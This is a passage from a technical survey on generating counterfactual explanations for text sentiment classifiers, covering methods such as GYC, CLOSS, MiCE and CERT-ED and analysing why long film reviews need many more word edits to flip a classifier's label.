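If the only two candidate words have scores of 2 and 1 after noise is added, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. A temperature of 0.1 gives 0.99995 and 0.00005, which is almost a definite choice. Lower temperatures make the mixtures more like real tokens but make the gradients less useful, because small changes in the scores then have either almost no effect or a very large one.

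Guo and colleagues add penalties for disfluent text and for departing from the original meaning. The whole objective is differentiable, so a single optimisation can adjust all positions together. The fluency penalty is a sum over tokens, not an average, so one very unlikely token adds as much to the penalty in a long text as in a short one. Their attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDb from 93.0% to 3.0%. These were adversarial examples, and a search for counterfactual explanations would have to drop or weaken the penalty for changing the meaning.

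The classifier may give the mixture a label that it would give none of the likely replacements. In the toy example, 0.40 of "drags", 0.25 of "moves" and 0.35 of "flies" give a logit of about +0.2, which meets the optimisation's goal. But the most probable word is "drags", which restores the original text and its logit of −2.5. Drawing a word at random would also return "drags" 40% of the time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some texts drawn from a successfully optimised distribution don't fool the classifier, so they keep drawing until one does or they reach a limit.

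Words in different positions can also clash, because the method draws each one independently and can't specify which choices belong together. If it gives equal weight to "not" and "very" in one position, and to "boring" and "exciting" in the next, it may produce "not boring" or "very exciting", but it's just as likely to produce "very boring".

Straight-through methods reduce the mismatch by evaluating real tokens throughout. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) uses one to optimise prompts, keeping a continuous vector for each position. At every step the program finds the nearest real token, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the continuous vector. Small steps therefore accumulate, even if the nearest word doesn't change at first. In the toy example with a step size of 0.25, the nearest word is still "drags" after the first step, "lingers" after the second and third, and "moves" after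 the fourth, which flips the label. The drawback is that the program computes the gradient at the real token but applies it to the continuous vector, where a different update may be needed.

Both approaches remain in use. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) divides gradient-based prompt methods into those that approximate gradients for discrete tokens and the more common ones that optimise continuous vectors. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses relaxed tokens much like those of Guo and colleagues.

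### GYC: steering a language model as it writes

A language model always outputs real tokens, so steering one avoids the need to turn vectors into words afterwards. Madaan, Padhi and colleagues (2020), in *Generate Your Counterfactuals*, do this with GPT-2, in a method they call GYC. As GPT-2 processes a text, it stores a set of vectors for the tokens so far, and it uses them to predict the next token. GYC adds an adjustable change to this stored history:

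Ĥₜ = Hₜ + ΔHₜ

Gradient descent can adjust ΔHₜ freely, because the history never has to correspond to a word. The process has two stages:

1. GYC looks for changes to the history that make GPT-2 reproduce the original text, working from left to right, one token at a time. Otherwise GPT-2 would simply write a new text.
2. It then reduces the weight on exact reproduction and adjusts the history further to raise the score of the target label. Another term rewards variety, so that the model doesn't keep producing the original.

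GYC can pass gradients from the label back to the history if the classifier accepts GPT-2's word scores as input. When the classifier accepts only finished text, GYC generates several versions and makes those with high label scores more likely.

Madaan and colleagues tested GYC on Yelp review sentences of at most 15 words. It changed the label in 70% of cases, compared with 11% for replacing a random word with BERT's suggestion. A separately trained classifier assigned these labels, so 70% isn't quite the flip rate for the classifier that steered the edits. GYC also changed the sentences more, with an average similarity to the original of 0.61, compared with 0.83 for random replacement. It turned "1st time burnt pizza was horrible" into "1st time burnt pizza is delicious", which is grammatical and only six words long, but "burnt" no longer fits.

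Madaan and colleagues say the reproduction stage is the obstacle for longer texts because it takes a lot of computation. It has to recover every token of the original before any editing begins, and a 230-token review is up to about fifteen times as long as their longest Yelp sentences. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) instead starts from BART, a language model that already reproduces its input almost exactly, and steers BART's hidden states in a similar way.

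### CLOSS: optimised embeddings, then a search over words

In *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, Pope and Fern (2021) combine gradients with a language model and a search. Their method, CLOSS, uses optimised embeddings only to suggest replacements, then tests them on the classifier being explained.

#### Candidates from optimised embeddings

CLOSS first finds embeddings E′ that the classifier would give the target label y′:

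minimise CE(M(E′), y′) + Σⱼ |e′ⱼ − eⱼ|

M is the classifier, and CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the target label's probability. The second term is an L1 distance, like the one in the loan example, which favours leaving most of the numbers unchanged. But it measures movement in embedding space, not how many words will have to change.

In CLOSS, Pope and Fern feed the optimised embeddings through the classifier's own encoder (the layers below its final output) rather than looking for the nearest word. A language-model head, a layer that turns the encoder's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then suggests replacements based on the surrounding text as well as the vector at that position. CLOSS excludes the original token from these suggestions. It saves the embeddings after each of 30 optimisation steps and takes one new suggestion per position from each,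 which gives 30 candidates per position.

Training a classifier changes its encoder, so the original language-model head no longer matches the encoder. Pope and Fern retrain the head on the 1,000 texts they want to explain, which is quick.

#### Shapley values for combined effect

CLOSS then estimates how useful each candidate would be alongside other changes. For this it uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and measure what a player contributes, on average, to the teams it could join. Here a player is a substitution s, a team is a set of substitutions L, and the team's value V(L) is how far it moves the classifier's score towards the target:

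SV(s) = average V(L) over sets with s − average V(L) over sets without s

If sets that include "flies" raise the positive probability by 0.35 on average, and sets without it by 0.10, the Shapley value of "flies" is 0.25. HotFlip's score instead estimates the effect of making one more swap to a particular text. But a Shapley value is a single number per substitution, so it can't show that two particular substitutions cancel each other out.

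Trying every possible set of substitutions would take far too long. CLOSS uses gradients to pick the most influential positions, up to the maximum share of tokens it may change, normally 15%. It then samples random sets that change half that many tokens. Each classifier run contributes to the estimates for all the substitutions in the set.

#### Beam search

The final step builds the edit one substitution at a time. CLOSS keeps the 15 best partial edits and extends each with the 15 compatible substitutions that have the highest Shapley values. It runs the classifier on every result and ranks the results by the target label's probability minus the share of tokens changed. The search stops as soon as the classifier assigns the target label to one of them. It tends to find small edits because it tries them before larger ones, though it doesn't necessarily find the smallest.

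#### Results on short IMDb reviews

Pope and Fern compared CLOSS with HotFlip on two classifiers, one built on BERT and the other on RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. They used their own token-level version of HotFlip without the rules for preserving meaning. A tuned version had a beam of 100 instead of 10 and made the extensions of each partial edit change different positions. They also removed parts of CLOSS to measure what each part contributed. In each cell of the table, the RoBERTa result comes before the BERT result:

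| Method | Failures | Tokens changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 4.2% / 4.1% | 3.1% / 2.8% | 72 / 99 |
| HotFlip, original settings | 37.0% / 22.8% | 6.5% / 5.2% | 145 / 140 |
| HotFlip, tuned | 7.1% / 4.5% | 5.1% / 4.2% | 122 / 129 |
| CLOSS without embedding optimisation | 7.3% / 8.4% | 3.3% / 3.2% | 63 / 95 |
| CLOSS without the retrained head | 5.5% / 7.5% | 3.2% / 2.9% | 74 / 102 |
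| CLOSS without Shapley values | 9.4% / 11.6% | 5.7% / 5.1% | 85 / 116 |

A failure is a review for which the method found no valid edit within the 15% limit, so CLOSS had a flip rate of about 0.96. Tuning nearly eliminated the difference in failures between HotFlip and CLOSS, but HotFlip's texts remained much less natural by perplexity, as expected of a method that ignores plausibility.

Removing the Shapley values from CLOSS nearly doubled the share of tokens changed. A wider beam didn't make up for the loss, so good estimates of combined effects seem to matter more than testing additional combinations. These estimates require extra computation, however. CLOSS ran the RoBERTa classifier an average of 558 times per review, compared with 305 for tuned HotFlip.

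CLOSS failed more often without embedding optimisation, but its text was more natural. Pope and Fern explain that optimisation makes a label change more likely but can create embeddings unlike any the language model has encountered in real text. One CLOSS edit changed "I loved this mini series" to "I lovedoo mini series", which removes the praise by inventing a word. The version without optimisation also used the original language-model head instead of a retrained one, so the comparison combines two changes. But leaving out only the retraining hardly affected perplexity, so optimisation probably accounts for most of the difference.

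McAleese and Keane later tested CLOSS without optimisation on SST-2 sentences, allowing changes to 30% of the tokens. It flipped 96% of the labels, compared with 63% for HotFlip, but made larger changes. Newer methods often avoid differentiating through words. In one approach from *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025), a language model writes several edited texts from a prompt that includes an example with the classifier's labels. The method then uses the classifier's labels for the edited texts to choose which one to keep.

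### What changes in longer reviews

The CLOSS results come from 1,000 reviews of at most 100 words, with an average of 57.4. At that length, changing 3% of the tokens means changing about two words, and CLOSS often flipped the label by changing one or two sentiment words while the rest of the review still supported the original label. In the human evaluation, which used shorter texts of at most 50 tokens, eight people ranked three edits of each text by grammar. CLOSS had an average rank of 1.54, against 2.50 for HotFlip. These rankings don't show whether people would find its edits to a 230-token review acceptable, or whether the edited texts made sense as a whole.

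Some of these difficulties don't depend on length. No word lies halfway between "drags" and "flies", however long the review is, and the error in estimating a single swap doesn't grow just because the text is longer. HotFlip still needs only one gradient to score every possible swap, although that gradient takes longer to compute for a longer text. CLOSS also samples a fixed number of sets for its Shapley values, about 300 with the standard settings.

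The trouble comes from making many changes together, because they can interact. Changing 5% of a 20-token sentence takes one swap, but changing 5% of a 230-token review takes about 12. Those 12 swaps form 66 pairs, and the swaps in each pair may reinforce or cancel each other. Recomputing the gradient after each swap helps, but a swap that looked best at the beginning may turn out to be unnecessary or harmful once the others are in place.

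Sampling from relaxed tokens can also change words that should stay the same. Suppose the optimised distribution gives each of these words a 99% chance of staying. In a text with 20 such words, all of them stay in about 82% of draws. With 230 words, this falls to about 10%, and the average draw contains 2.3 accidental changes. To produce equally clean edits in a long review, the distribution must give each of these words a much higher chance of staying.

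CLOSS's 15% limit allows changes at about 9 positions in a 57-token review and 34 in a 230-token review. With 30 candidates per position, the short review has around 260 candidates and the long one has 1,035. Each of the 300 sampled sets contains about four substitutions for the short review and 17 for the long one, so each candidate is still covered about five times. But with 17 substitutions in a set, the effect of any one of them is harder to separate from the rest.

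Pope and Fern ran CLOSS on long IMDb reviews while varying how often it evaluated each substitution. For both short and long reviews, the failure rate was fairly stable once CLOSS evaluated each substitution at least five times, and perplexity showed a similar trend. In long reviews, the total number of classifier runs fell as CLOSS put more effort into the Shapley values, because better estimates shortened the beam search that followed. This didn't happen in short reviews, probably because there were far fewer combinations to search. The result is encouraging for CLOSS because sampling doesn't have to become much more thorough to keep failures stable, but it doesn't show how readable the long edits were.

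Their analysis of failures on the short reviews suggests that more computing power can solve part of the problem. Raising the number of candidates per position from 30 to 300 cut the failure rates to 0.4% and 0.3%, so valid edits within the limit usually existed. When CLOSS considered every position instead of the most influential 15%, failures rose to 6.2% and 9.3%. They fell below 1% only when Pope and Fern also evaluated each substitution more times, which made the estimates more precise.

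Training can fail on long texts too. Robeer and colleagues' CounterfactualGAN trains a neural network to write the edited text. *CREST* (2023) reports that when CounterfactualGAN was trained on IMDb for comparison, it did not converge despite many attempts, possibly because the reviews were too long.

### Counterfactuals that stay in representation space

All these complications arise because the counterfactual must be readable text. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) avoids them by leaving the counterfactual as a vector. BERT can summarise an entire text in one vector, and a simple classifier can predict a label from it. The method alters this vector to represent the same text with one concept changed, such as a restaurant review with good service instead of bad.

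They first use a set of texts labelled for the concept to split each vector x into two parts. One part, x∥, contains the information from which a linear classifier could predict the concept. The other part, x⊥, contains no such information, and they leave it unchanged. Then they replace x∥ with the value that would be typical of a text with the same x⊥ and the new concept value z:

x∥ (new) = W(z) · x⊥ + b(z)

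Linear regression on texts with concept value z gives W(z) and b(z). Suppose each part is one number, and a review that complains about the service has x⊥ = 3 and x∥ = −2. If the regression for reviews that praise the service gives x∥ = 0.5 · x⊥ + 1, the altered vector still has x⊥ = 3, but x∥ becomes 2.5. The classifier then predicts from the altered vector, without search or decoding.

This method measures how the prediction responds to a chosen concept, whereas a counterfactual explanation usually looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Lemberger and Saillenfest checked it against restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect. When people's edits changed the food from bad to good, the predicted rating, on a scale of one to five stars, rose by an average of 1.83 stars, compared with 2.15 for the altered vectors. For service, the figures were 1.36 and 2.02.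 The altered vectors moved the rating in the correct direction but overestimated the effect of service by almost half.

The method also found gender bias in a classifier that predicted occupations from short biographies. Of the male interior designers whom the classifier labelled correctly after the gender in the vector was changed, it had originally labelled 38% as architects. Altering the vectors also recovered eight of the ten biased pairs of occupations that an earlier study had identified by swapping gendered words in the texts.

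The altered vector has the same number of components whether the text has 20 words or 230, so the number of possible edits doesn't matter. But the vector can't be turned back into a review. With embeddings of single words, Lemberger and Saillenfest could look up the nearest word, and changing the gender of "bridesmaids" gave "groomsmen". No comparable table exists for whole reviews. For the heist review, the method could estimate how much the rating would rise if the writer had liked the pacing, as long as someone had already labelled a set of reviews for pacing, but it couldn't show which sentences would have to change.

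## Why replacing a few sentiment words rarely flips a long review

A program has to replace enough words to move the logit across zero, however well it chooses them. The number depends on the margin and on how far each replacement moves the logit. A long review usually contains more evidence for its label than a short one, so its margin tends to be larger, but replacing one word may have no more effect than it would in a short review.

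### Counting swaps in an additive classifier

The problem appears even in a very simple classifier that adds 1 to the logit for every positive word, subtracts 1 for every negative word, and ignores all other words. Replacing a positive word with its antonym lowers the logit by 2.

Suppose a classifier's logit is the number of positive words in a review minus the number of negative words. Swapping a positive word for a negative one then lowers the logit by 2. A 20-word review with three positive words and no negative ones has a logit of 3, so two swaps lower it to −1 and make the label negative. A 230-word review with 30 positive and 8 negative words has a logit of 22. Three swaps lower it only to 16, and flipping the label takes twelve.

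For a review with p positive and q negative words, where p is larger than q, the smallest number of swaps is

k = ⌊(p − q) / 2⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. The table applies this to four reviews:

| Review | Positive / negative words | Logit | Swaps needed | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words, only praise | 3 / 0 | 3 | 2 | 10% |
| 230 words, mostly praise | 30 / 8 | 22 | 12 | 5.2% |
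| 230 words, only praise | 38 / 0 | 38 | 20 | 8.7% |
| 230 words, mixed | 20 / 18 | 2 | 2 | 0.9% |

From the first row to the second, the number of swaps rises from two to twelve, while the share of words changed falls from 10% to about 5%. By normalised edit distance, the edit to the long review is therefore the more minimal of the two, although a reader has more changes to take in. The share falls mostly because the eight negative words already cancel some of the praise.

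The mixed review is just as long, but two swaps flip it because its margin is only 2. So length matters mainly because it gives a reviewer room to give more evidence for one side. The heist review from the beginning has five pieces of negative evidence (the slow first hour, the dialogue, the music, the sleeping friend and the rating) and one of praise. If each counts for 1, the logit is −4, and three of the five have to change to flip the review.

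Someone editing the mostly positive review by hand might conclude that the edits do nothing. At a logit of 22, the probability of the positive label is 1.0000 to four decimal places, and it is still 1.0000 after six swaps. Only the logit shows that the edits are halfway to flipping the label.

Changing any 12 of the 30 positive words is enough to flip the long review, so it has about 86 million equally small edits, compared with three for the short review. An explanation that presents one of these edits does little to show why it changes those 12 words rather than others. This may partly explain why Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers agreed less about where to edit as reviews got longer.

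A classifier that averaged over the text instead of adding would be no easier to flip. The logit of the long review would be 22/230, or about 0.096, a much smaller margin, but each swap would lower it by only 2/230, so flipping the review would still take 12 swaps. The averaged logit also corresponds to a probability of just 52%. To be confident about long reviews, the classifier would have to multiply the average by a large number, which would increase the margin and the effect of each swap by the same factor.

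Real classifiers give some words much more weight than others, and in some long reviews replacing a single strong word is enough to change the label. A word's effect can also depend on the other words in the review, which isn't possible in an additive classifier.

### One word's influence in a transformer

BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, neural networks that combine words through attention. In each layer, every position in the text takes a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so each word gets a smaller weight on average in a longer text.

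The network computes the weights from scores. If all the scores lie between −A and A, the largest weight that one of n words can get is

e^A / (e^A + (n − 1) · e^(−A)) ≤ e^(2A) / (n − 1)

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, used this bound to prove that changing one input symbol changes a transformer's output by O(1/n). The notation means that, for long inputs, the change is at most some constant divided by n. The proof follows the change through the network:

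1. Before the first layer, only the vector at the changed position differs.
2. In each layer, the vector at that position can change by an amount that doesn't shrink with n. All the other positions receive the change through the average, so their vectors change by at most a constant divided by n.
3. The number of layers is fixed, so the constants multiply only a fixed number of times. The classifier reads its output from a position other than the changed one, where the change is still O(1/n).

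The proof assumes soft attention, which gives every position some weight, rather than hard attention, which selects only the highest-scoring position. It also assumes that the rest of each layer is Lipschitz, meaning that a change in its input can't grow by more than a fixed factor. Hahn contrasts this with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a stored state. In these networks, one word can greatly affect the final state however long the text is.

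This result only partly explains why long reviews resist small edits. It limits how far a word can move the output but doesn't establish how large the margin is. As with the averaging classifier, the limit and the margin could shrink together.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, give an example in which they do. They built a transformer by hand to recognise strings of zeros and ones that start with a 1. Its logit is

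z = ± ½ · e^c / (e^c + n − 1)

with a plus if the string starts with a 1 and a minus otherwise. The constant c sets how strongly attention focuses on the first symbol. With c = 1 and n = 230, the logit is about ±0.006, so the probability is either 50.15% or 49.85%. Changing the first symbol hardly moves the output, just as Hahn's result requires, yet it always flips the label.

#### Why the bound is weak at ordinary lengths

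The constants in the proof are so large that the bound has little to say about a review of 230 tokens. Even within a single layer, the largest possible attention weight depends heavily on the range of the scores:

| Scores between | Largest possible weight of one token in 230 |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.4% |
| −1 and 1 | 3% |
| −2 and 2 | 19% |
| −3 and 3 | 64% |

If attention scores range from −3 to 3, one word in a 230-word review can receive more attention than the other 229 combined. In a text of 23,000 tokens, its weight could be at most 1.7%, so the 1/n decline matters only for texts much longer than a film review. Hahn also cites studies of trained transformers in which attention often concentrated on one or a few positions.

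The constants then multiply from layer to layer. For a network with the 12 layers and 12 attention heads (parallel attention computations) of the standard BERT model, the factor in front of 1/n is more than 10^27, even with the most favourable values for everything else. With n = 230, the resulting limit is too large to be useful. Hahn says that the results are asymptotic and may not be conclusive about the practical limits of real systems.

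One of the assumptions also fails for many transformers because they use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation. This turns both (0.006, −0.006) and (0.000006, −0.000006) into (1, −1), so a difference that attention has diluted can return to full size. Chiang and Cholak prove that a transformer with layer normalisation can be as confident as desired about a property that depends on a single symbol, regardless of input length. Practical implementations add a small constant to the variance before dividing, which limits the amplification. With that constant, the confidence of Chiang and Cholak's hand-built networks still fell with length, but less than without normalisation.

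Dilution did cause trouble in training, where transformers that learned to check the first symbol on short strings sometimes failed on longer ones. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the string's length fixed this, because it keeps the weight on an important position from shrinking as the number of other positions grows.

The mathematics therefore doesn't show whether a real classifier's decision about a 230-word review depends on one word or thirty. Experiments that remove parts of the text give a better idea.

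### Repeated evidence

Reviewers who like a film tend to say so more than once. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* notes that ERASER film reviews often repeat the same relevant information many times. If a classifier can reach its decision from any one of several passages, changing one leaves others that support the same decision.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a way to count such passages. They call a set of words a sufficient input subset if the classifier would reach the same decision from those words alone, with no words to spare. To hide the rest of the text, they replace each word's embedding with the average embedding of the vocabulary. Their search works backwards:

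1. Hide the words one at a time, always choosing the word whose loss lowers the classifier's score least, until every word is hidden.
2. Restore the words in reverse order, beginning with the last one hidden, until the score reaches the threshold for the decision. The restored words are a sufficient subset.
3. Hide that subset permanently and repeat the search on the remaining words, until they no longer support the decision.

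The resulting subsets share no words. Their effect on an edit depends on how the classifier combines evidence. Suppose it scores three sentences separately, and each is positive enough to decide the label. If the classifier uses the highest score, each sentence contains its own sufficient subset, and an edit has to weaken all three to change the label. If it uses the lowest score, the three sentences together form one subset, and weakening any one of them is enough. Repetition therefore makes a text harder to flip only to the extent that the classifier behaves as if it used the highest score.

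Carter and colleagues applied the method to a recurrent network that predicted ratings for a beer's aroma from written reviews. In one enthusiastic review, they found three separate subsets of words, each sufficient for a strongly positive prediction. The median subset contained 3.9% of a review's words, or about nine words in a 230-word review. Removing most of the other words hardly changed the prediction, which then fell steeply as the last few were removed.

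But most reviews had only one or two sufficient subsets, which seems to suggest fairly little repetition. The strict threshold is probably part of the reason, since a prediction counted as strongly positive only at 0.85 or above on a scale from 0 to 1. In the additive classifier, the 30 positive words in the long review form three sufficient subsets of ten if the decision requires a logit of at least 10, but 30 subsets of one word each if any logit above zero is enough. The lower threshold is the relevant one for a counterfactual explanation, which only has to cross the decision boundary.

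#### Removing the evidence that people marked

The ERASER benchmark includes film reviews in which people marked the passages that supported the label. DeYoung and colleagues proposed testing such evidence by deleting it and measuring how much the classifier's confidence falls:

comprehensiveness = P(label | full text) − P(label | text without the evidence)

In one set of experiments on film reviews, researchers deleted the words that various scoring methods ranked as most important to the classifier. Averaged over deletions of different sizes, up to half of the text, the classifier's confidence fell by between 0.129 and 0.187, depending on the scoring method, compared with 0.058 for words chosen at random. These are small effects for deletions that remove so many words.

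In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) deleted the passages that people had marked as rationales and measured the change in RoBERTa's confidence. In the film reviews, people had marked about 82 words on average, or 11.3% of the text. Across six datasets, the deletions lowered confidence by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, and film reviews had the second-largest fall.

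If RoBERTa's confidence in a label starts near 1, a fall of 0.3 to 0.5 leaves it at about 0.5 to 0.7 on average, where 0.5 is an even split between the two labels. This average may combine reviews that flipped completely with reviews that barely changed. Even so, the fall took around 82 deletions per review, far more than a small edit. The annotators weren't asked to mark all the evidence, so some of the remaining confidence probably comes from passages they left unmarked.

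Carton and colleagues then looked for redundancy within the marked passages by taking words out of the marked set at random, in steps of 5%. They made two measurements at each step:

- They showed RoBERTa only the words that were still in the marked set. For film reviews, its confidence fell slowly as the set shrank, so many of the marked words were unnecessary as long as others remained.
- They showed RoBERTa the review without the marked set, so that each word taken out of the set went back into the review. Its confidence recovered quickly, so a few restored words made up for much of the missing evidence.

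Together, these results indicate that the evidence of sentiment is redundant, most strongly in the film reviews. The quick recovery is the bigger problem for flipping a long review, because an editor who finds most of the evidence but misses a few phrases may lose much of the effect.

Deleting praise only removes positive evidence, whereas replacing it with criticism also adds negative evidence. In the additive example, flipping the long review would take 23 deletions instead of 12 replacements. The deletion experiments show that the evidence is redundant, but they probably overstate how many antonyms an editor would need.

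### Evidence that antonym swaps miss

An editor working from a list of sentiment words and their antonyms can miss some of the evidence for the label, or change it in the wrong direction. Negation, plot summary and limits on a classifier's input length all cause these problems.

#### Negation

*Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2023) quotes a review that says a coffee has "no flavor, no taste, no aroma", calls it a poor choice, and tells readers not to try it or buy it. Of these six complaints, only "poor choice" contains a negative adjective. The other five depend on "no" or "not", so they remain when "poor" is replaced with "excellent".

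Negation can also give a swap the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose a mostly positive review says that the ending was "not good", and an editor working from a word list tries to make the review negative by replacing "good" with "bad". The ending is now "not bad", which makes the review more positive. The additive classifier would still score the change as negative, because it ignores "not" and counts "good" as praise. A classifier that accounts for negation may score the review as further from the negative label, and the editor then needs at least one more swap to compensate.

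Some negated sentences need several changes at once. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) includes a film review that ends by advising people not to watch the film "unless you like such a low class torture". GPT-3, a language model from 2020, changed this to "watch it unless you don't like such a high class torture". It moved the negation and replaced "low" with "high", but the result is hard to understand. When GPT-3 also received words from real reviews of the opposite sentiment, it wrote "definitely watch it if you like such a high class production". That sentence makes sense, but it took four replacements to reverse one piece of advice.

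#### Plot summary

Much of a film review is description rather than opinion. Dixit and colleagues observed that several sentences in an IMDb review describe things like the plot and cast without conveying sentiment. People who rewrote reviews to reverse the opinion changed only a few sentences. Long reviews should therefore be easier to edit than their word count suggests, because 100 more words of plot don't add any opinions to change.

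A classifier may treat words that express no sentiment as evidence of a review's sentiment. Song and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned to associate the name Spielberg with positive reviews. The name has no antonym, so an editor who replaces only sentiment words can't remove its contribution.

These small contributions can add up. Suppose 150 of the supposedly neutral words in the mostly positive 230-word review each add 0.05 to the logit. None of them would stand out in a list of important words, but together they raise the logit from 22 to 29.5, so flipping the review takes 15 swaps instead of 12. A 20-word review with ten such words would gain only 0.5 and still need two swaps.

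#### Text outside the input window

BERT can process at most 512 tokens at once. An average IMDb review fits, but the ERASER film reviews average 774 tokens. A classifier that cuts off the excess would use only about the first two thirds of a review of that length, and the discarded text may include the final verdict. DeYoung and colleagues avoided this by passing longer texts through BERT in pieces and combining the results with a recurrent network.

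When a classifier cuts off part of a long review, the words it drops have no effect on the label, so fewer words have to change to flip it. But the edited review is then more likely to contradict itself, because changing the dropped sentences wouldn't help the search flip the label.

Insertions and deletions also change which text fits in the window. Inserting ten tokens near the beginning pushes ten others out, and deleting 82 brings in 82 from further on. The label may change because of text that entered or left the window instead of the words the editor chose. A counterfactual explanation built from such an edit would give the wrong reason for the change.

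### How often antonym swaps flip the label

Song and colleagues made the most direct measurement while trying to make classifiers more robust by training them on automatically edited texts. They used eight sets of reviews and four sets of posts labelled for toxic language. Four of the review sets came from Amazon (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products) and contained longer texts.

Their program edits a text in three steps:

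1. It uses gradients to estimate how much each word in the training texts influences the classifier, and keeps the top 20% as candidates.
2. It replaces each candidate in the text with its antonym. If the word has no antonym, a neutral mask token takes its place. The program measures how much the replacement changes the classifier's output probabilities.
3. It keeps the two most effective words and tries adding other candidates to each, up to groups of three words. The words in a group needn't be next to each other.

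When the program replaced only the single most influential word, it flipped fewer than 10% of the labels on each of the four Amazon sets and a higher share on the sets with shorter texts. Replacing the most effective group of up to three words raised the flip rate on every dataset. Trying three groups and counting a success if any of them worked raised it a little further. Song and colleagues explain the low rates by saying that more words must change to flip the meaning of a longer text.

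This fits the additive example, in which one swap can flip a positive review only if the logit is 1. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the Amazon sets also differ from the others in subject matter and number of training texts, and nobody compared short and long reviews from the same set. Apart from the limit of 10%, the results appear only in a bar chart, so it is hard to say exactly how much the word groups helped.

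The choice of replacements probably lowered the flip rates too. A mask token removes evidence without adding any for the other label, so in the additive example it has half the effect of an antonym. A dictionary antonym may not be the word that moves the classifier most. Pope and Fern's CLOSS, which wasn't limited to antonyms, flipped nearly all of its short IMDb reviews with about two replacements each. The difference is so large that length probably doesn't explain all of it.

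Song and colleagues also counted flips in a flawed way. They compared the classifier's label for the edited text with the true label, not with its original prediction, so a review it had already misclassified counts as flipped even if the edit did nothing. BERT misclassified between 19% and 25% of reviews in the Amazon test sets, so a flip rate below 10% would be surprising there. The flip rates probably come from the training texts, which the classifier would have fitted more closely. If so, the error should be small and would mostly make the edits look more successful than they were.

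Newer editors still do better on short texts. *iFlip*, a method from 2026, has a language model revise its edits in response to feedback, and Wang and colleagues report that it flips labels more easily when texts are shorter. They also found that feedback listing the words most important to the classifier produced lower flip rates than other kinds of feedback. This finding rests mainly on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the important words are harder to identify than in film reviews. Still, the result suggests that a better list of important words won't be enough if the editor changes only those words.

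### How many edits a classifier is guaranteed to withstand

A failed search doesn't prove that no small edit exists, since the program may have missed it. Certified robustness methods prove that no edit up to a certain size can change the label. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) does this for any combination of word insertions, deletions and substitutions.

Their method makes thousands of copies of a text and deletes most of the words in each copy at random. A RoBERTa classifier trained on such fragments labels every copy, and the majority decides. A single edited word can't influence many of the votes, because most copies don't contain it. The number of edits that the vote is guaranteed to withstand is

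r = ⌊log_d (1 − g/2)⌋

where d is the probability of deleting a word and g is the winning label's lead as a share of the votes. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence, since the method estimates the lead from a sample. With d = 0.9 and a lead of 0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.75, and the result is 2.

For IMDb, Huang and colleagues deleted 90% of the words, which left about 23 scattered words from an average 231-word review. The vote across these fragments still gave the correct label for 88.3% of reviews, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier reading the full text. This is strong evidence that film reviews are redundant, although the result depends on combining many fragments, and the classifier that labelled them had learned to deal with gaps.

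The guarantees vary widely between datasets:

| Texts | Average words | Words deleted | Median guarantee | Highest possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 38 | 80% | 2 edits | 3 edits |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 231 | 90% | 2 edits | 6 edits |
| Spam detection | 228 | 90% | 6 edits | 6 edits |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 6 edits | 6 edits |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 8 edits | 13 edits |

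The last column follows from the formula when all votes agree. Part of the apparent increase with length comes from the deletion rate, because a higher rate allows larger guarantees. For spam and unreliable news, the median is the highest value the method could prove, so those texts may be much more resistant than the median indicates.

The film reviews are the exception, with the same median guarantee as the news items despite being six times as long. They are also guaranteed to withstand fewer edits than spam messages of almost the same length. A guarantee of 2 at this deletion rate means that about 69% to 77% of the fragments received the same label, and the rest received the opposite one. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment is more sensitive to small changes, such as the presence of the word "not". Mixed opinions could have the same effect, since a random fragment of a favourable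 review may contain mostly complaints.

These figures are lower limits for a classifier that votes over fragments, so three edits may not be enough to flip the median film review. The figures also don't apply to an ordinary classifier that reads the full text once. They are evidence against a simple rule that every additional hundred words requires a fixed number of extra edits, because a text whose evidence all points one way can withstand at least three times as many edits as a typical film review of the same length is guaranteed to withstand.

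## Rewriting spans and sentences instead of single words

A phrase such as "put my friend to sleep" has no antonym, but a language model can replace it with "kept my friend laughing". Editors that rewrite whole phrases can therefore change evidence that a list of sentiment words misses. MiCE, the best-known of these editors, changed two words of the 25-word review at the beginning, but it usually changes many more in reviews of ordinary length.

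### How MiCE edits a review

MiCE uses two models: the classifier being explained and an editor, which is a version of the language model T5 with about 220 million parameters. For IMDb, Ross and colleagues explained a RoBERTa classifier with an accuracy of 95.9%. They first trained the editor on labelled reviews:

1. MiCE computes the gradient of the classifier's score for the review's label with respect to each token's embedding. Adding up the absolute values of the gradient's components gives each token an importance score.
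2. It hides the highest-scoring tokens, between 20% and 55% of the review. Hidden tokens that stand next to each other become a single blank.
3. It writes the label in front of the review and trains the editor to restore the hidden text.

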